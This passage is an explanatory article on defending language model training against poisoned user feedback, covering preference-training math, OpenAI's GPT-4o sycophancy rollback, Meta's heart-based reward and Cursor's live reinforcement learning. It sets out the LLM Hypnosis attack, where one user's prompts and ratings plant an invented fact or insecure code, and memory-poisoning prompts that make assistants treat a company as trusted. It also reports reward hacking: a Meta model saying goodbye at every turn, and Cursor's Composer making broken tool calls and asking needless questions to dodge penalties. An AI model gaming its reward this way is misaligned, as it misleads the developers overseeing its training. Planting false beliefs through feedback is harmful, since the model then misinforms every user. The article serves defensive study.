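# Defences against adversarial feedback in language model training

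## How feedback trains a language model, and when feedback is adversarial

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT writes its answers by sampling from those probabilities. Companies first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it with human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they liked more probable. A rater is anyone whose judgement is recorded for this purpose, whether a paid annotator or a member of the public who clicks a thumbs-up.

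Some raters may have goals other than improving the assistant. One might want the model to repeat a false story about a company, and another might want it to write code with a known security hole. Poisoned feedback is feedback that someone gives to make the trained model behave as they want. A company can defend against it when collecting ratings, cleaning the data, training the model, or testing it before release. What each defence can do depends on how ratings change the model.

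### From the button to a changed model

A user types a prompt, and the model samples an answer, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the user clicks a thumbs-up, the company stores the prompt, the answer and the label as one record. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) represents a feedback dataset as a list of such triples. Some interfaces instead show two answers side by side and let the user pick the better one, and the record is then a preference pair. Weeks or months later, the company trains its current model on the accumulated records, tests the result, and releases the new version to all users. The click then affects answers to people who never saw the original conversation.

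OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model looked good in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. On 28 April the company started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

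Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests an attacker. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI did not determine how much of the shift came from user feedback. Even so, the episode is good evidence that ordinary users' clicks influence a widely used model, and that a bad result can pass the checks before release.

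### Training through a reward model

Companies have two main ways to use feedback records to change a model. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate model to imitate the raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how highly raters would judge the answer.

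The link between that number and the labels is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The formula has no term for why a rater chose an answer, so a false label counts as much as a true one.

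In the last step, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. No human labels these answers, so a mistake in the reward model can spread to prompts that no rater saw. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. To keep the policy from producing nonsense that scores highly, the training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed earlier version, the reference model. A positive number $\beta$ scales the penalty.

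### Training directly on the labels

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their starting point was a known result: the best policy under that penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. Solving for the score gives $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains contains no reward model, and training can minimise it directly:

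$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$, while the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. $g(y)$ measures how far training has moved the log-probability of an answer from its value in the reference model. The symbols $\sigma$ and $\beta$ keep their meanings from above, and the logarithms are natural. The loss falls as the policy shifts from $y_l$ towards $y_w$, relative to the reference model. This method is called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and its drawback for a defender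 is that there is no reward model to inspect before the labels affect the policy.

DPO needs pairs of answers, but a thumbs-up button rates one answer at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method that learns from these single ratings. They called it Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it. For each rated answer, KTO measures how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. It compares this figure with a baseline, which estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference model overall. Training pushes the figure above the baseline for answers marked good and below it for answers marked bad. Using only these ratings, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

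In KTO, a label has little effect on the policy when the answer lies far from the baseline in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO therefore tends to ignore records that conflict badly with the current policy, many of which may be mislabelled, but that it may also ignore correct records that are hard to learn. This gives little protection against poisoning, because the policy and the reference model are usually identical at the start of training, so every answer sits at the baseline and a false label has as much effect as any other.

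### One preference pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with A 20% of the time, B 60% of the time, and something else 20% of the time. A rater marks A as better than B. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. The update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B with equal weight, and this weight declines as the policy comes to match the label.

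Training continues until it has doubled the weight of A and halved that of B. Real training spreads a change this large over many small steps. The weights are now 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has fallen to 0.626. If the rater had marked B instead, an update of the same size would have gone in the opposite direction.

| | Before training | Rater marks A | Rater marks B |
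|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20% | 44% | 7% |
| Answer B | 60% | 33% | 80% |
| Anything else | 20% | 22% | 13% |

Unlike in the toy case, both answers can become rarer in practice, because DPO rewards a wider gap between them. If A had dropped to 10% and B to 7.5%, the loss would be the same 0.626, but 82.5% of the probability would now be on answers that nobody rated. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this happens even when training on one prompt with one-word answers. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more probable. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in a single training step, an answer gains probability when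 it wins its comparisons more often than the current policy implies. Since a label determines only which way the gap moves, a defender has to look at the model's answers to know what it will write.

### Four kinds of bad label

The simplest bad label is a random error, where the rater misread the answer or clicked the wrong button. Raters can also disagree without either making a mistake, because they prefer different answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat. Errors and differences in preference both lower an agreement rate,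 so it does not measure either one separately.

Some raters misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own taste. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case with the tools of voting theory. In its worst-case example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. That single rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Removing the incentive to lie can also lead to a worse policy. Without further assumptions, any method under which no rater ever gains by lying can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average satisfaction, where $k$ is the number of raters.

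Raters can exaggerate their preferences because the Bradley-Terry model infers how strongly a rater prefers an answer from how often the rater picks it. An honest rater who slightly prefers A might pick it in 55 of 100 similar comparisons. A rater with the same slight preference who picks A all 100 times reports a far stronger one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds, however, that if raters can misreport only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to lie.

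Targeted poisoning has the narrower aim of getting a particular claim, product or coding habit into the model's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish it from strategic misreporting. A strategic rater cares about the model's answers in general and so gains nothing from making them useless. Poisoners can rate everything outside their target honestly, which also makes them harder to detect. The same prompt, answer and label could come from any of the four, so a single record is not enough to tell them apart.

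Averaging over many raters reduces random error. Suppose 70% of careful raters would prefer A to B, and everyone clicks the wrong button one time in ten. The expected share for A drops to 66%, which is still a clear majority. With 100 independent labels the recorded share will typically land within about five points of that figure, and with 10,000 within half a point. More raters don't remove honest disagreement, but they give the company an accurate count of it. The trained model's preferences need not match that count. For a single pair with a 60:40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of A against B are about 58 times what they were in the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the minority's answer can still remain the more likely one, if the reference model favoured it by more than that factor.

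Poisoned labels all err in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. If attackers supply 29% of the labels on that pair and always choose B, the majority for A disappears even when no honest rater makes a mistake, and a larger dataset with the same proportions does not restore it. More honest raters would help if they rated the same question, but an attacker can pick a question that nobody else asks. Ten false ratings in a dataset of a million are 0.001% of the records, but they may be all the evidence on their topic.

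### What an attacker may control

How much damage a rater can do depends on which parts of the record the rater supplies.

| Attacker controls | Typical position | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Annotator who receives fixed pairs | False judgements on the assigned pairs |
| Prompts and labels | Ordinary user with a rating button | Choice of topic, and praise for a suitable answer when one comes up |
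| Prompts, answers and labels | Vendor or contributor who supplies finished records | Writing the exact text that training will reward |
| The training platform | Insider or intruder | Direct changes to the data, the code or the model |

The steps are less even than they look in a table. Ordinary users cannot type the model's answer for it, but their prompts strongly influence what it writes, and Hillel and colleagues showed that prompts and votes alone can be enough to plant a false claim. Some attackers also don't fit on the ladder. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that includes an attacker who supplies training examples without controlling their labels. It also lists control of the model and control of the source code as separate capabilities. Statistics on ratings are of little use against an attacker who has either of those, so the company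 needs ordinary computer security.

An attacker can alter a preference dataset by flipping labels or injecting data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defines a label flip as reversing the preference in an existing pair, which leaves the dataset the same size. Data injection adds new records. A user who votes on a conversation they created is injecting data. An annotator who deliberately marks the worse of two assigned answers as better produces the same record as a label flip. Experiments on flips often let the attacker choose freely among all the labels in a dataset, which is far more than one annotator controls.

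### What a defence has to achieve

A defence aims to keep the target behaviour out of the released model. A company could stop raters from introducing that behaviour by discarding all feedback, but its model would be much worse. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Even after its failed update, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A defence therefore also has to preserve most of what honest raters contribute, and an experiment that reports only how many attacks were blocked doesn't show whether it does.

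Defences must also avoid silencing minority raters, which conflicts with the aim of catching poisoners. A speaker of a less common language, or a specialist who knows that the popular answer is wrong, will depart from the consensus much as a poisoner does. Feedback data already tends to be narrow. More than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was in English, and the InstructGPT paper says that the model was aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. A filter that drops whoever disagrees with the majority would make such data narrower still. Those contractors disagreed with each other in more than a quarter of their comparisons, so disagreement by itself is weak evidence of bad faith.

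## Which feedback systems are in use and who can reach them

Companies collect feedback from users who rate answers, users whose behaviour they observe, paid annotators, and visitors to public comparison sites. These channels differ in how easily an outsider can join them and how soon a false label could affect a released model.

### Ratings in chat products and editors

ChatGPT users can explicitly rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI used these ratings to train the failed GPT-4o update of April 2025. Meta AI, the chatbot in Meta's apps, also lets users press and hold an answer to attach a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used those hearts to train a reward model.

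Some companies use ratings less directly. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) summarises a talk in which Lee Robinson, an engineer at the code-editor company Cursor, described its practice. Users click a thumb or write a comment, Cursor classifies the weaknesses they report, and its researchers build evaluations and harder training tasks around them. A false complaint therefore has to get past the person or software interpreting it before it can influence training. Zed, another code editor, stores a conversation only if the user rates a response in it. This helps protect users' privacy, but it also lets an attacker add conversations to the dataset by rating them.

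### Accepted code as a label

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Nobody has to click a rating button, yet every suggestion shown produces a label. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They illustrate its training with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the developer accepts with probability $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

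$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Under this simple version of the reward, one false acceptance offsets the penalty from three honest rejections. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training calculation is only valid for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint (saved version of the model) to collect data for the next step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures imply that for the same number of requests, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

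A company can also use acceptance data without changing the language model. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to compute a score from 11 features of the situation, and hid the suggestion if the score fell below 15%. They guess that this model predicted acceptance. If so, false acceptances would affect when a suggestion appears, but not what it contains.

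### Paid annotators and public votes

An outsider cannot become a paid annotator just by opening an account. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors had to pass a screening test, and the company or its supplier knows whom it is paying. In Meta's work with heart reactions, Han and colleagues still trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on comparisons by paid expert annotators. Paid labels also tend to take longer to reach users. Cursor's Tab team says that, unlike Cursor, most providers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new model every few months.

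On public comparison sites such as Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to rank models. It has also published datasets of votes, which developers can use for training, so rigged votes could distort both the rankings and the models trained on them.

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the companies' accounts discussed in this section leave the point out.

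| Channel | Who can give feedback | Identity check | Use | Time to a released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT thumbs | Users who rate an answer | Not disclosed | Training, in the April 2025 update | Not disclosed |
| Meta AI hearts | Users who react to an answer | Not disclosed | Training, and comparing models before release | Not disclosed |
| Cursor Tab suggestions | Developers who see a suggestion | Not disclosed | Training | 1.5 to 2 hours |
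| Cursor Composer interactions | Developers who use the coding agent | Not disclosed | Training | About 5 hours |
| Cursor thumbs and comments | Users who send them | Not disclosed | Evaluation and design of training tasks | Not disclosed |
| Zed ratings | Users who choose to rate | Not disclosed | Improving the product; training not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Paid annotation | People the company or a supplier hires | Screening test at InstructGPT | Training | Usually months |
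| Arena votes | Any visitor | No account needed when the site opened in 2023 | Ranking models; published votes can train them | Depends on who reuses the votes |

Companies have a reason to keep their identity checks secret, since an attacker could use the details. But without those details, outsiders can't judge how hard it would be to run many fake accounts on these services.

### Heart reactions at Meta

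Annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want the same things as the product's users. Han and colleagues at Meta wanted to train on users' own reactions. They considered signals including thumbs ratings, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They looked for a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

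To check the last point, the team compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who were going to stay anyway may give more hearts. The team chose hearts partly because of this correlation and partly because hearts tended to follow encouraging answers.

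Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. The team assembled a million examples and oversampled messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of the set. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and the label. An answer without a heart counted as negative, even though most users who liked an answer presumably moved on without leaving one.

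The rarity of hearts is a problem for defenders. At the normal rate, 100,000 messages produce about 100 hearts, and one person can produce as many by sending 100 messages and putting a heart on every answer. Oversampling then makes hearts a hundred times more common in the training data than in normal use. Limiting how many hearts one account can contribute would reduce an attacker's advantage, but Han and colleagues do not mention such a limit.

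The reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, predicted hearts fairly well. On conversations later than its training data, it scored an answer with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the team judged it useful mainly for tone and style.

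Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the annotators' reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of zero in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Meta assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

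| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million answers. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% gain is much more certain. Han and colleagues describe the training as maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score of their most successful model.

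The side effects matter most for poisoning. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model earns a higher reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant chat. This habit of ordinary users was enough to change how the model ends conversations, and an attacker could try to create a similar pattern on purpose.

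The team calls user feedback "occasionally adversarial". It also noticed that the heart model sometimes penalised proper refusals, since few people put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such records with a lightweight safety classifier helped only marginally, so the team did no major filtering, kept the adversarial examples, and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. This may work for dangerous instructions, which the safety model had learned to penalise. It is less likely to work for a friendly answer that repeats a false claim about a company, because the safety model was not trained on that kind of error and the heart model can barely detect it. The helpfulness model might catch some of these answers, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

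### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains why Cursor began training it on live use. A simulation can reproduce a developer's computer quite faithfully but can't reproduce the developer as well, and training on real interactions removes the error this causes.

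In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses them to update the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there is no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

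Cursor tested Composer 1.5 on users who let the editor choose their model. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues published neither sample sizes nor margins of error, so readers can't easily judge how reliable the two smaller changes are.

They do describe two cases of reward hacking in detail. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward on a difficult task by making a broken call, and training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Asking a clarifying question postponed a risky edit and avoided the penalty for bad code, so the share of responses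 with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

The discarded calls illustrate a risk of defending a model by deleting suspicious feedback. The rule for which records to drop is part of the reward, so training can exploit it even without an attacker.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a safeguard that simulations lack. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will complain, and each complaint helps the company repair the reward. This safeguard depends on users noticing the fault. A developer will soon notice an agent that keeps asking questions instead of writing code, but may not notice a security hole in working code for years. Until then, the code counts as an edit that the user kept.

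The short cycle also leaves little time for human review. If staff looked for suspicious accounts once a week, more than 30 checkpoints could be released between reviews, each trained on reactions to the previous one. Test suites would have to catch the problem before then, but a suite that checks for regressions in coding ability may not include a question about the attacker's target.

It is unclear whether the cycle still runs. It was only ever part of Composer's training, and the main reinforcement learning for the next version took place in simulated sessions (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits harder synthetic tasks and written hints about specific mistakes, and does not mention real-time training. In his talk later that year, Robinson said that Cursor was still comparing checkpoints on live users and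 using their feedback to design evaluations and training tasks. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August, and Cursor (2026) did not mention the cycle when it announced the sale. The product has been called Grok Build since 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

### What the terms of use allow

A company's terms determine whose behaviour can enter the training data. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* as of June 2026, developers who turned off the editor's Privacy Mode allowed the company to store their prompts, code and editor actions and to train models on them. The same model can come with different terms in different products. Zed offers models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and has contracts in which those companies agree not to train on its customers' data. Developers who connect Zed to a provider with their own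 key are covered by the provider's terms instead.

Opt-outs can increase attackers' share of the feedback, because honest users may refuse for good reasons, such as an employer's rules about confidential code, while an attacker will always agree. Suppose a service has a million equally active users and 100 of them are attackers. If everyone allows training, the attackers supply 0.01% of the feedback. If only a fifth of the honest users allow it, the attackers' share rises to about 0.05%. Companies can still offer opt-outs, but they should count only the users who contribute feedback when estimating their exposure.

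### Motive, and the lack of reported cases

Businesses already try to influence what assistants recommend. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance, and one company sold security products. The links were typically behind a button offering to summarise a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, and this prompt also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for adding such buttons to a website was easy to find.

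This is a different channel from feedback. The instruction goes into one user's saved memories, where that user can find and delete it, and the model does not change. Poisoned feedback has to survive a training run, but could then affect everyone who uses the model. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported tricks failed when Microsoft tried to reproduce them.

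The finding does show that companies have a motive. All those in the sample were real businesses, not criminal groups, and they used the method when it took little more than installing a plugin. Ratings are less attractive to a marketing department because the result is uncertain and may take months to appear. A cheap service that promised results could make them more attractive, much as the ready-made buttons did for memory.

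In the accounts discussed here, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor report no confirmed case of poisoned ratings changing a released model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The companies alone hold the records that would reveal an attack, and they may have commercial reasons not to disclose one. They may also fail to notice an attack, because the damage may be just a slightly too favourable answer about a single product. OpenAI did not establish how much user feedback contributed to the change in GPT-4o, even though that change was obvious.

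A company could get better evidence by attacking its own feedback system. Its staff could open ordinary accounts and use ratings to promote a harmless invented fact, without telling the team that monitors feedback. If that team finds the accounts, the company learns how long detection takes. If it doesn't, the company could train an isolated copy of the model on the same feedback to see whether it learns the invented fact. None of the companies discussed here has published such a test.

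## How one user's ratings can change a model for everyone

Academic researchers can't test a company's feedback system from the inside, but they can train open models on feedback that they have poisoned themselves. Hilel and colleagues did this in *LLM Hypnosis*, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. Their hypothetical attacker has a prompt box and two rating buttons, like any other user. After training on this attacker's ratings, models often chose an invented fact over their usual answer, even without the attacker's prompts, but they rarely wrote the invented fact when asked an ordinary question.

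### Rewarding an answer that the user cannot write

Attackers can influence the answers they rate because they also write the prompts. An attacker words a prompt so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes its usual one, then gives the false answer a thumbs-up or the usual one a thumbs-down. Every part of the resulting record is genuine, since the model wrote the answer and a user rated it.

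The answers have to vary because training cannot raise the probability of an answer that is already certain. In a simple model with two possible answers, the push from one thumbs-up is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of the rated answer. The push is 50 times as strong at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$. It is stronger still when $p$ is close to zero, but then the false answer almost never appears, so the attacker rarely gets a chance to rate it.

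In a 2026 workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues report that the attack prompt drew the false answer 68% of the time from Zephyr-7B and about 47% from Qwen 2.5, both open models, and 43% from OpenAI's GPT-5. This part of the attack therefore works on a commercial model too, but only OpenAI could test whether the ratings would have changed GPT-5 through training.

### Why the effect reaches other users

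A language model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so what it learns from a strange prompt can affect its answers to ordinary ones. When training makes a sentence about an imaginary animal more probable, it also strengthens the association between the animal's name and the false description. That association can then affect the answer when another user asks about the animal in plain words.

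The overlap should be larger when the rated conversation resembles the ordinary question. Consistent with this, Hilel and colleagues tried two kinds of attack prompt and found that the one more like the test question had the stronger effect. They measured how far the change carried over but did not examine what happened inside the model, so the explanation is still inferred from how such models work.

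### Traces in the feedback records

In the sample records published with the study, the false statement already appears in the user's prompt, and the answer repeats it almost word for word. A defender could look for this overlap. It sometimes occurs with honest users too, for example when they ask for a text to be proofread, so it is a reason to look closer but not proof of an attack.

The poisoned records also repeat one another. In the sample settings, a language model generates ten invented details about the target, and a script reuses them until it has enough records. Two hundred records made this way would contain many near-copies, which a company could find by comparing rated answers with each other.

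Other signs appear only in an account's whole history. An attacker approves of answers that contain a particular claim and disapproves of those that don't, however well written. An attacker also has reason to rate nearly every answer, whereas users at Meta gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. A dataset with only prompts, answers and labels doesn't contain these signs, so the company has to check for them before it removes the account information.

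An adaptive attacker could hide some of the traces by rewording the claim or spreading the ratings over fake accounts. Hilel and colleagues did not test whether any of these traces would reveal the attack, or how much less effective the attack would be if disguised.

### Results when the model had to choose

The experiments used open models with 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the team used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, to train on 2,000 feedback records, 200 of which were poisoned. The published settings are for Zephyr-7B-beta. The team made one pass through the data in batches of 33 records, so each of the roughly 60 updates included about three poisoned records on average.

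The first target was an invented fact, that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. Individual answers added details, such as that it has three tails. The second was a set of four false financial headlines, including one about a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The third was Python code that contacts a website without checking its security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper impersonate the site.

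Most of the results come from forced-choice tests, in which the model picks between given answers. Open-ended tests instead let it write its own.

| Target | Poisoned records | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Forced choice | 51% or 65%, depending on the attack prompt; baseline 5% |
| Invented animal, if the attacker can write the records | 200 of 2,000 | Forced choice | 97%; baseline 5% |
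| False financial news | 100 added to 10,000 clean records | Forced choice | 73%; baseline 34% |
| Insecure code | A few hundred | Open-ended | 60% of answers |
| Invented animal, preliminary run | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% of answers |

An attacker who can write training records directly raises the score by 92 points. An ordinary user, who can only submit prompts and ratings, raises it by 46 or 60 points, half to about two-thirds as much. Preventing users from writing the model's answers therefore weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

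The financial news result is the study's best evidence on dilution. The poisoned records made up 1% of the data. At the same batch size, about two updates in three would have contained none, yet the model's preference for the false headlines rose by 39 points. On their poster, Hilel and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the number of poisoned records and that ordinary feedback does not dilute it. They add that it even helped the false behaviour carry over to new prompts.

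That conclusion fits the idea that feedback on other topics does not contradict the false claim. But the clean records came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, so they included no ratings from honest users disputing the headlines. A company whose users often ask about the same events would have such ratings. The experiment shows that unrelated feedback gives little protection, but it did not test how much honest feedback about the same events would help.

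### Picking a false statement and writing it

In these forced-choice tests, the model saw one poisoned statement and one ordinary answer, so a model with no preference would pick the poisoned one about half the time. A score of 51% means the model went from rejecting the invented animal to being roughly indifferent. The 65% score shows a real but modest preference.

A model can also favour a false statement over an alternative while almost never writing it. Suppose that, before training, the model gives the false statement in 1 of 10,000 answers to an open question and the alternative in 20. If training raises the first number to 30 and leaves the second unchanged, the model now picks the false statement in a forced choice, but a user who asks the open question will see it in only 0.3% of answers.

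The open-ended results suggest that something like this happened. Invented facts mostly did not appear, and the 16% rate in the preliminary run required poisoning half of all the training feedback. The poster gives even lower rates for training on large amounts of data, 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news. But its forced-choice figure for false news is higher than the paper's, at 86.7% compared with 80.7%. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the gap between the open-ended and forced-choice results.

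Even an 11% rate would be serious in a released product, where the model would give about 1,100 false answers to a question asked 10,000 times. But no realistic attacker would supply half of a large company's feedback. For a plausible attacker, the study provides much stronger evidence that they could change a preference than that they could spread a false claim to other users.

Insecure code is the exception, appearing in 60% of the answers that the model wrote itself, possibly because the model could already write it. The attack only had to make one familiar setting more common in otherwise unchanged code, whereas the invented animal required a new description. The model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so a company relying on such a benchmark would have missed the problem. Still, the team tested only one kind of vulnerability, and other coding mistakes may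 be harder to introduce.

The effects were small under DPO, which trains on preference pairs. The reported figures are 11% and 5%. If these are increases, they are far below the 46 and 60 points under KTO, and if they are final rates, the lower one only equals the 5% baseline in the main KTO test. The large effects in the study come from KTO, so a company that trains differently can't assume it would see the same numbers.

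The team's experiments left out several parts of a real feedback system. A script assembled the training records from prepared statements, so nobody had to get hundreds of ratings through a live product. Neither KTO nor DPO uses a reward model, while Meta combined its heart reward with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements. The team did not test a commercial pipeline or any defence. In the 2025 version, they acknowledged that companies might already have filters that reduce the problem, and said they had contacted major providers.

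### What changed between the two versions

The 2025 version said that its analysis covered only KTO and one model, and that its small set of targets might limit how far the results generalise. Its summary nevertheless made the strong claims that the attack could give a model factual knowledge it did not have before, and that even very restricted feedback could control behaviour in fine detail.

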